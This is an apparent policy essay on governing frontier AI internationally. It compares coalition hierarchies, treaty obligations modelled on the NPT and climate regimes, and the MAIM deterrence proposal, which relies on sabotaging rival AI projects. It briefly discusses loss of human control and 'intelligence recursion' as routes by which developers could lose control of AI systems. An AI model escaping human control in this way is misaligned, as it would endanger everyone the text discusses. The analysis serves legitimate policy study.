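Belfield wrote in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small and insignificant. That judgement is now out of date, because Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. A chip register and audits would help, but mainly with chips not yet sold.

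**Safety.** Belfield argues that a clear lead would relieve the pressure to race and give the leader time to test its systems. But the leader would have to choose to use the time that way. The entente strategy relies on the threat of military superiority, which gives its members a reason to build the most powerful systems as fast as they can. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that the strategy is gaining support among American and allied specialists in national security, technology and AI safety. But the safety case for it is weak unless the leader accepts limits on its own development.

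Amodei does propose limits at home. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises his proposal, under which outside experts would test frontier models and governments could block any that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. The United States would have to adopt such rules before it could credibly demand them of others. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and their governments regulate them in good faith. He warns that governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects and may be lenient with companies they see as national champions. No follower state could correct weak regulation in the leading state on its own, and the safety premise seems the weakest of the five.

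Lake has evidence that states can benefit from subordination. In a statistical study of many countries, he finds that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence. He also finds that they trade more and that the dominant state is more likely to help them in a crisis. In return, they tend to join its wars, even when they have no immediate interest in them. The defence figures are consistent with states exchanging sovereignty for protection, but some of these states may also spend little because they face few threats. The figures also don't show that a leading state could protect anyone from a dangerous AI system.

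A simple calculation shows how much depends on reliability. Suppose that access to the leader's chips and models is worth 10 to a follower, that obeying the leader's rules costs it 3, and that building its own technology or buying from a rival is worth 4. These figures are invented. Following is then worth 7 and is clearly better. But if there is a chance q that the leader cuts off even an obedient follower, following is worth

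10(1 − q) − 3

which exceeds 4 only if q is below 30%. A better offer from a rival supplier lowers the limit further: if resisting is worth 6, q has to be below 10%. O'Keefe expects Chinese technology aid to come with fewer conditions, and he notes that some countries in the Global South think existing programmes, such as those for nuclear energy, have delivered less than they promised.

More generous benefits would help, but O'Keefe points out that they can undermine the regime. A country that has received chips or a model's parameters can keep them even if it breaks the rules. The leader therefore has reason to offer services it can switch off, such as remote access to a model, while followers have reason to want benefits they can keep.

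### Three American attempts

The United States has not adopted any of these proposals in full, but it has tried parts of them. The export rule of January 2025 came closest to a formal hierarchy, because it sorted the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most countries faced limits on how many they could import. Countries in this middle tier could get better terms by meeting American security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main provisions took effect, so nobody knows whether the middle-tier countries would have complied.

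The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, argued for keeping the tiers but changing which countries were in each. It thought the rule asked too much of friendly countries and wanted better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also wanted stronger action against smuggling to China and deals with states that might otherwise side with Beijing. It warned that excessive control would shut American companies out of large markets and slow AI development.

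Without tiers, the United States bargains with countries one at a time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States continue to help the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes it in compute. The Gulf states would get much more compute than they could otherwise obtain, and in return would stay behind the United States. McConaughey and colleagues' comparison suggests that a leader might prefer separate deals because a state that dislikes its terms cannot appeal to a common rule. The disadvantage is that separate deals do not produce a common safety standard.

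Pax Silica, an American-led grouping concerned with the supply chain for chips and AI, relies more on attracting members. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion essay, notes that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January. They have no diplomatic relations, so both must have seen some value in membership. This only weakly supports the premise that followers gain, because joining requires little of a member. A better test of a hierarchy's strength is whether members obey orders they dislike, such as an order to give up a profitable customer.

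In June 2026 the leading state withheld models rather than chips. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce on 12 June required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Earlier that week, Amodei had published his plan for sharing AI's benefits within a coalition. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay in the American law and security journal Just Security, criticises the lack of an established procedure for such cases.

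The episode is good evidence that Washington can exclude others quickly, since one order to one company was enough. But it does not support Lake's account of a bargain in which followers lose access only if they disobey, because a restriction on foreign users cuts off loyal allies along with rivals unless it makes exceptions. There may have been sound security reasons for the order, but a government whose hospitals or cyberdefences relied on these models would still have to raise its estimate of q.

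### The undeclared run under hierarchy

In the test case, the leading state orders its rival to stop the suspected run and threatens to cut off its chip supply. If the rival still imports most of its chips and cannot replace them, an embargo would shrink its share of the world's compute by more than half each year. The rival may well give in rather than lose that much compute over one model. But the suspected run could finish within weeks or months, so the leading state has to persuade the rival before the embargo does any real damage.

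If the leader has already banned chip sales to the rival, as the United States did with its best chips for China, it has little left to withhold. It would have to offer something instead, and Belfield's agreement lets a state that passes inspection buy chips again. Chips that need a renewed certificate would give the leader a faster way to put pressure on the rival. If half of the rival's chips needed such certificates, the leader could immediately halve the rival's largest possible training run by refusing to renew them. A rival that foresaw this would refuse to buy these chips, or would keep its most sensitive work on chips of its own.

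Belfield argues that an adversary that cannot win the race can accept the leader's dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate, possibly with cyberattacks or even military strikes. A rival with 15% of the world's compute is strong enough to consider all three. If it is innocent, it could most easily clear itself by opening the site to inspectors, but that would also reveal its capabilities to a state that reveals nothing in return.

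The embargo also needs the support of states that have hardly any compute, such as the one that makes the lithography machines. They would lose sales by joining, and they have only the leader's word that the run exists. If they ask for evidence and get it, they may come to see the punishment as rightful, which is what Lake means by authority. If the leader orders them to comply without showing evidence, they may do so this time but start looking for other customers. They have no right to inspect the leader's own data centres, which have room for a much larger run.

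## Differentiated obligations: who owes what

Lawyers call obligations differentiated when one regime gives different classes of states different duties. A leading state that sets the terms alone also decides what it owes in return. A treaty can treat states just as unequally, but it lists the duties of strong and weak states in the same text, and any member can point to a breach.

Treaties sort states on four main grounds: status, or what a state possessed on a given date; capability, or what it can do and afford now; past contribution, so that the states that did most to cause a problem do most to solve it; and the risk that a state's activities still pose to others.

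The criterion used to classify states matters partly because it affects whether a state can change class. If the criterion is a fixed cut-off date, a state that missed it can never change class. Capability and risk can rise or fall, so classes based on them can change, but somebody has to keep measuring both. A state's past contribution can only grow, though a latecomer's may overtake that of states that started earlier.

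Unequal duties can favour weaker states as well as stronger ones. Nuclear law puts its tightest restrictions on states without nuclear weapons, while climate law has placed greater demands on rich states than on poor ones.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds a bomb later.

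Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and records through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not require the five to accept safeguards. In return for the other members' commitments, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those able to help to share equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

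These duties differ greatly in precision. The first non-nuclear members had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating a safeguards agreement, which then had to take effect within 18 months. Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Members may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state without safeguards, so a buyer that refuses inspection loses its supply. A nuclear state that fails to disarm faces no comparable penalty.

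Each of the five nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can block an amendment. Until 1995 the other members had some leverage, because the treaty initially ran for 25 years and they could have extended it for only another fixed term. That year the members made it permanent. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

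Members have long disagreed about what Article VI requires. The nuclear states tend to read it as a duty to negotiate, with no timetable. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding opinion that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The nuclear states can point to deep cuts since the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and some nuclear states are adding warheads.

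Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Although the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, other states could see that accepting inspectors had not protected a non-nuclear member from attack by a nuclear one.

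Iran was only part of the problem. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks about disarmament. Geo News reports that negotiators removed a direct call for Washington and Moscow to start work on a successor to New START. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

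The treaty is still in force. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda calls it "not broken, but bent" and notes that its members still regard it as essential to the nuclear order. A regime can evidently survive for decades while one side doubts that the other is keeping its part of the bargain. It is harder to say how much the bargain itself contributed to the treaty's survival, since the superpowers also used threats and security guarantees to keep other states from building bombs.

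### The climate bargain

The 1992 UN climate convention gives all states a duty to protect the climate, in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It expected industrialised countries to cut their emissions first, because they had put most of the extra carbon dioxide into the air and could best afford the cuts.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding emission limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement of that kind, and the United States never joined. The protocol grouped countries using a list drawn up in 1992. China became the world's largest emitter in the 2000s, and Singapore and Qatar became richer than many countries with limits, yet all three were still classed as developing. The principle was based on past contribution and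 capability, but in practice a country's obligations depended on how it had been classified in 1992.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 softened the division. Every member must submit a plan and report on its progress, but each chooses its own target, and the agreement does not oblige it to meet that target. Rich countries "should" take the lead in cutting emissions and "shall" provide money to poorer ones. Negotiators also qualified the old principle with the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which allows a country's duties to grow as it develops. This brought nearly every state into one system, but with weaker obligations. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

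Self-chosen targets work poorly for frontier AI. Emissions add up across countries, so extra cuts in one can make up for a shortfall in another. But loss of control over an AI system could begin in a single laboratory, and caution elsewhere would not make up for it. A treaty on frontier AI can therefore vary who pays and who gets help, but poverty can hardly justify letting a country train a dangerous system.

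### Sorting states for frontier AI

A treaty with a cutoff date could license only those states whose developers had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025. This rule would be simple to apply, and because the date has passed, no state would have a reason to rush to qualify, as with the NPT. But it would permanently favour the countries that raced first. It would also misdirect inspections. If two leading states held 90% of the world's compute and the treaty exempted them, as the NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states, inspectors would spend their time on the other 10%.

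Past contribution is a weak ground for limits, because AI has left no accumulated harm comparable to carbon dioxide in the air. It may be a better reason for asking leading developers to pay, since they have profited from text and images produced by people all over the world. Capability and risk are the best grounds for assigning obligations. Both would put the heaviest duties on the states with the largest training runs, though risk also depends on how carefully a state supervises its developers.

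The table shows one way to divide duties and benefits on these grounds.

| Class | Main ground | Duties | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers, such as the United States and China | Capability and risk; past contribution for payments | Declare large training runs, admit inspectors, test models before release, pay most of the costs | Assurance about each other's conduct; continued commercial use of their models |
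| Chip-supply states, such as the Netherlands and South Korea | Capability, through control of a chokepoint | Record sales of chips and machines, refuse buyers that reject inspection | A say in the rules; compensation for lost sales |
| All others | Low capability now, with some risk from data centres they host | Declare large data centres, allow no hidden training runs on their territory | Access to models and compute; places on inspection teams |

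The United States belongs in the top two rows because its companies also design most AI chips. Malaysia would start in the last row, but it hosts foreign data centres and could do more harm than most states by failing to oversee them. A treaty would probably have to attach some duties to data centres above a certain size, whatever class the host state is in.

### A narrow core joined to access

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, July 2026), from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, is the most recent detailed plan of this kind. It proposes binding rules for only two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports. Everything else, including rules on content, data and industrial policy, would stay national.

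Stauffacher models the proposal on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Regulators identify those banks by combining figures such as size with their own judgement. Similarly, the proposed rules would apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and show abilities well beyond earlier systems. The European Union already presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, so the proposed rules would cover a much narrower group. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would review the threshold regularly to keep pace with better algorithms.

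The test is the same for American, Chinese and European models, and Stauffacher thinks this makes the rules negotiable between rivals. It would still produce very unequal duties at present, since few countries have developers anywhere near the threshold. Signing would place little burden on the other countries now, but the burden may grow later, when a country that has raised the money for a frontier model has to obey rules that the leaders never faced while developing theirs.

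Stauffacher expects most states to reject binding rules unless the same agreement gives them access to the technology. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of the main international AI governance initiatives. The NPT offers a model for trading restrictions for access, but also a warning, because much of the Global South thinks the sharing promised in Article IV never fully happened. Stauffacher therefore wants access that is funded and arrives early.

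The financial analogy has a limit. Regulators could require large banks to hold more capital because they already supervised the banks closely and could read their accounts. AI developers are not under comparable supervision worldwide, and the two states with the most to declare are rivals.

### One standard, enforced through trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a single standard for all states. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, checking whether a jurisdiction's rules meet an agreed minimum and whether its authorities enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

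Existing bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force already work along these lines. It lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat business with those countries more cautiously. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin and draw in others through trade. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that this approach would also give companies less reason to fear that foreign inspectors might leak their secrets, because national regulators would do the monitoring. The new organisation could do the monitoring for governments that lack the staff.

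Suppose certification costs a state 3 units and its trade in the affected goods is worth 10. If staying out means losing its trade with certified states, joining pays once those states account for more than 30% of that trade. A state with a large home market might have only 4 units of trade at stake, so joining would pay only above 75%. The trade pressure is therefore greatest on small trading countries and weakest on a dominant power, where the largest training runs take place. The plan needs at least one of the biggest markets among its founders, and it would work much better with both the United States and China.

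Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI systems had helped design a car or write its software. A more serious gap is that Trager and colleagues leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they think need separate rules. In the case of the undeclared training run, the rival could avoid the civilian rules just by calling the run military. Since the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army, a civilian regime would depend heavily on states using that label honestly.

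### The charge of discrimination

India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later, Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He argued that India had always sought either global disarmament or equal security for all, while the treaty approved the weapons of five states and its supporters preached disarmament to everyone else. He also pointed to India's position between China and Pakistan, and asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not there.

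Indian officials had been calling the regime a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*. *Think Again* argues that outsiders can see the comparison's political force, especially in former colonies, without accepting it, and that states will not keep supporting a regime they consider unfair.

Singh was defending a decision his government had already taken, so his essay is poor evidence of why India built the bomb. Having two nuclear-armed neighbours might have been reason enough, whatever the treaty's terms. But his objection to the cut-off date is sound regardless of his motives. Testing a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 did not make a state more trustworthy with one, and a rule based on present capability avoids that arbitrariness. Such a rule would not remove a state's fear of its neighbour, which an AI treaty could address only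 by restraining the neighbour too.

The Federation of American Scientists' *News Fighting Proliferation* contains an argument against the view that non-nuclear states are owed technology or disarmament for accepting discriminatory safeguards. The argument goes back to a 1958 Irish resolution at the UN, which arose from concern that more nuclear states would mean more accidental wars and more "catalytic" ones, in which a small state's weapon draws the great powers into fighting. On this argument, states with and without nuclear weapons would both gain from avoiding such wars, so even discriminatory safeguards are worth accepting without anything in return.

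Suppose a strong state and a weak one each get 2 without a treaty, while an unequal treaty gives the strong state 8 and the weak one 3. The weak state gains by joining, however unfair it finds the division. But if 2 of its 3 are benefits promised for later, and it expects to receive them with probability r, joining is worth 1 + 2r, which is more than 2 only if r is above one half. The record of Articles IV and VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives weaker states some reason to assume a low r when a leading state makes them a similar offer about AI.

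The reply applies only partly to AI. A country with no frontier developers would benefit a good deal if others avoided a catastrophe, even if it never received a chip, but this benefit would come mainly from limits on the leading states. If an AI treaty copied the NPT and left those states uninspected, weaker states would have to accept the discrimination while the largest danger remained. *International AI Institutions* reports a related worry from a critic named Howard that central control over frontier AI would mostly entrench already powerful laboratories.

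Unequal duties are easier to defend if the leading states carry the heavier ones and the treaty specifies benefits as precisely as restrictions. For example, the treaty could set the amount of computing time that other members receive each year, and let them suspend some of their reporting duties if they do not receive it. Inspections of the largest data centres would have to continue regardless, since suspending them would harm everyone.

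### Access that does not spread the danger

Article V of the NPT suggests how states with frontier AI might share its benefits without handing over the technology. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. The nuclear state would keep the device and supply only the explosion. Little came of the idea because the explosions proved impractical, but sharing a technology's benefits while keeping control of it suits AI better.

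A leading state could let foreign hospitals, schools and companies use a frontier model over the internet while its parameters stay in a guarded data centre. For the most dangerous abilities, it could supply only the results. It might use a model to find security holes in a partner's government software and hand over the repairs, making the partner safer without giving it a tool for attacking others. Distillation could still get around part of this protection.

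Remote access also leaves the user dependent, and it can end quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the United States ordered the suspension of foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. War can end it too. Stauffacher describes attacks that month on data centres in the Gulf, on the ground that the centres supported one side's military operations. Banks, payments and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A treaty could require notice before any suspension, and a government could keep a weaker model on its own machines for emergencies.

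Stauffacher puts more weight on benefits that countries can keep. Most countries do not need to train a frontier model, because they can adapt an open one to their own languages, laws, farming or health care at a fraction of the cost. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, has public parameters, training data and methods. Adapting models that anyone can already download adds little new danger. But nobody can recall a model after publication. As the strongest open models approach the threshold of the binding core, a treaty would therefore have to require testing before release, even if that reduced the access it promised.

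Regions could also share computing centres, as European physicists share the CERN laboratory. A centre with 5,000 H100 chips running at full efficiency would take 231 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives inspectors ample time to notice. It could also serve many universities and public services. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years later the same centre could reach the same capability in 26 days. The agreement would therefore need to cover how the centre uses its chips as well as how many it has.

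Chips alone help little where electricity is unreliable, and about a third of humanity is still offline. Stauffacher therefore wants development banks to pay for electricity, internet access, computing and training together, and to fund open datasets in neglected languages. Hardly any of this would help a state build a dangerous system. Belfield would have the agency that checks safety standards also promote research and share benefits, much as the IAEA both inspects reactors and helps countries use nuclear technology. States may be more willing to admit inspectors from an agency that also helps them, provided that the agency does not overlook breaches to keep its aid projects going.

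## Balance of power: order through mutual deterrence

In a balance of power, each state holds back for fear of what the others can do. This requires no signatures, whereas a treaty with unequal duties still needs the strongest states to sign it and let inspectors in. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the theory its best-known modern form, argued that balances arise without anyone planning them. Under anarchy, states that want to survive resist whichever state threatens to dominate. A rough equilibrium can result even if every state would prefer to dominate the others.

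A state that is behind in frontier AI can balance by building its own strength, as China is doing with its domestic chips. It can also form an alliance, as the middle powers would if they pooled their compute. Both take years and may still not be enough. A faster option is to threaten an attack on any project that would make a rival dominant, and most recent writing on the balance of power in AI is about such threats.

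Arms control requires states to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them, whereas deterrence can restrain states through fear even when they agree on nothing. The two can work together, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets. States can deter one another without inspectors, but they still need spies to monitor their rivals.

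### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of mutual deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The three think great powers would behave roughly this way anyway, and want governments to make the arrangement more orderly.

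The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project preemptively rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that many objections miss this difference. A state can sabotage a project without first having to survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. The paper also sets a lower bar for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence, because MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

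They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It is also a likely way for a developer to lose control of its systems, so even the developer's allies would have reason to want it stopped.

MAIM works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance coming and stop it, the state making the bid believes they will, and the rivals keep their response limited. Critics have attacked each of these premises.

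### Can rivals see the bid and stop it?

Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence services spy on their rivals' technology even when much less is at stake. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that China could probably follow what happens inside American projects. But he points out that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than finding out how far work on it has progressed. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, Beijing might misjudge the decisive project even while watching it closely.

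David Abecassis, one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that a recursion could also run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections give it months or years, and that if it were faster, states could agree on an earlier warning sign. But the projections concern something nobody has seen, and an earlier sign would also appear in a larger number of harmless projects.

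It is also unclear what would count as the start of a recursion. Delaney suggests that the United States could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, so that China never had an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. The comparison is not very close, because everybody notices when a country loses its electricity, while the first weeks of a recursion might look like ordinary research from outside.

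The defenders of MAIM have a better case, at least for now, that a state could stop a project. Frontier developers depend on chips worth billions of dollars in a few known places, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could interrupt for months or years. Protecting the chips and the supply chain would take time and money that a developer wants for the race.

But if sabotage only destroys the project, it may not be much of a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, object that a state which gives in to the threat loses its programme too. Suppose that success is worth 10, a project costs 2, and a state that stays out gets nothing. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth

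10(1 − s) − 2

which is more than nothing as long as s is below 80%. A rival would need to be very good at sabotage to deter such a state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is a reason to expect MAIM to slow a determined state, and a weaker reason to expect it to stop one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is broadly sympathetic to deterrence and comes to a similar view: it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but not permanently.

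The critics also disagree with the plan about whether states should protect their AI projects. MAIM works best if projects stay vulnerable. Delaney lists steps that a government favouring MAIM might take, such as building data centres in remote places and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, counts hardening projects against attack among the main ways to prevent one, because an attacker that expects to fail has less reason to try. Weak security would also help criminals and smaller states to steal models. Yet *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. While projects were being hardened, a rival might decide to attack before it lost its gentler options.

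### Would anyone believe the threat?

Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could be disastrous for the attacker. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might take a threat of this kind for a bluff too. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change once governments grasp what is at stake, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression, and sabotaging it is a form of self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Deterrence depends less on the legal argument than on whether the threatened government believes its rival shares Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

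China may choose not to attack an American AGI project. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy the result by espionage and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what China hoped to steal. Delaney gives a related reason for restraint, which is that the leader may never get far ahead if the laggard can keep stealing models until late in the process.

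Deterrence is also difficult because states direct their threats at other governments, while companies build most frontier AI. Segal reports that American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government's budget for non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in 2025. The US government might sincerely accept a limit but fail to notice that an American company had crossed it. Delaney expects the government to take firmer control if China starts attacking, but that would be too late to prevent the first attacks.

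Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance how they would respond to particular developments, and to escalate in steps from cyber operations to open military force. Small attacks would show that a state was serious without starting a war. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which states already conduct against each other. Delaney warns that more serious attacks may look more hostile than intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces. Attacks on data centres have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its 2026 conflict with the United States, though neither host country had nuclear weapons.

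Rehman and colleagues also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but say it comes from the race itself. They are right that a frightened state may attack even without a doctrine. Still, a government that has prepared sabotage plans and told its rival where the limits are will find it harder to do nothing when it receives an ambiguous report.

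Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working, which is the product of three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he puts the chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war at 60%.

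The same figures imply about a 17% chance of a much worse outcome, in which an attack takes place and the United States does not back down. China delays the American project in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), and the United States does not back down in 40% of those. These are one researcher's guesses, but an argument that MAIM is likely to produce a settlement needs to explain why this outcome is less probable. Delaney does not say whether MAIM would be better than an American race. He writes that this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe with and without more time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

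### Why a state in decline may attack

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 that two states may fight even when both could do better under a settlement, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise how it will act once it is strong. Strategists call an attack meant to stop such a shift in power "preventive". A "pre-emptive" attack is meant to strike an enemy who is about to attack.

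Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute something worth 1 now and 4 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both amounts, and the war reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2. If they don't fight, the rival can concede as much as it likes now, but later it will concede only 4 times the declining state's chance of winning a war at that time.

Say the declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now and will have only 0.1 later. An attack now is worth

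0.5 × (1 + 4) − 0.2 = 2.3

and peace is worth at most

1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4

even if the rival hands over the whole of today's stake. The rival would have to promise another 0.9 for later, when it will be strong enough to break its word. So the declining state attacks, although a war wastes resources that the two could have shared.

If the state's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, peace is worth up to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and the rival can prevent a war by conceding at least 0.7 of today's stake. The rival can compensate the state for a fall to as low as 0.325, but even conceding the whole of today's stake would not make up for a larger one.

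Sabotage appeals to a state in this position because it may prevent the collapse while losing the state less than war would. If sabotage lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 but keeps its later chance of winning at 0.4, peace is still worth up to 2.4, slightly more than attacking. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the sabotage itself starts the war.

Doubt about the technology or a higher cost of fighting could also keep the peace. If the declining state thinks there is a chance u that its position will collapse to 0.1, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.5, peace is worth up to 3 − 1.6u. War is then better only if u is above about 44%. Even if the collapse to 0.1 is certain, peace can be better than war once war costs more than 1.1, which is more than the whole stake is worth today. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost that much.

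### How likely is a preventive attack?

RAND has studied this question more than anyone else. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025; final version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*) sets out the conditions that push leaders towards a preventive attack and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises the study's answer on whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues gave their general assessment in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more confident that states would act against a rival's project.

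History partly supports the RAND researchers. States have used force against nuclear programmes several times, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but the targets did not yet have nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would have no close precedent.

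According to the RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. Powell's model allows both effects, since u may fall on either side of 44% when the fear is vague.

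This makes it risky to warn governments about AI. Import AI asks whether to inform policymakers fully or to say little and hope for the best. Delaney's list for those who favour MAIM includes making China more aware of the dangers of a race. But a warning that persuades Beijing to negotiate could also persuade it to attack if it sees no peaceful way to restrain the United States.

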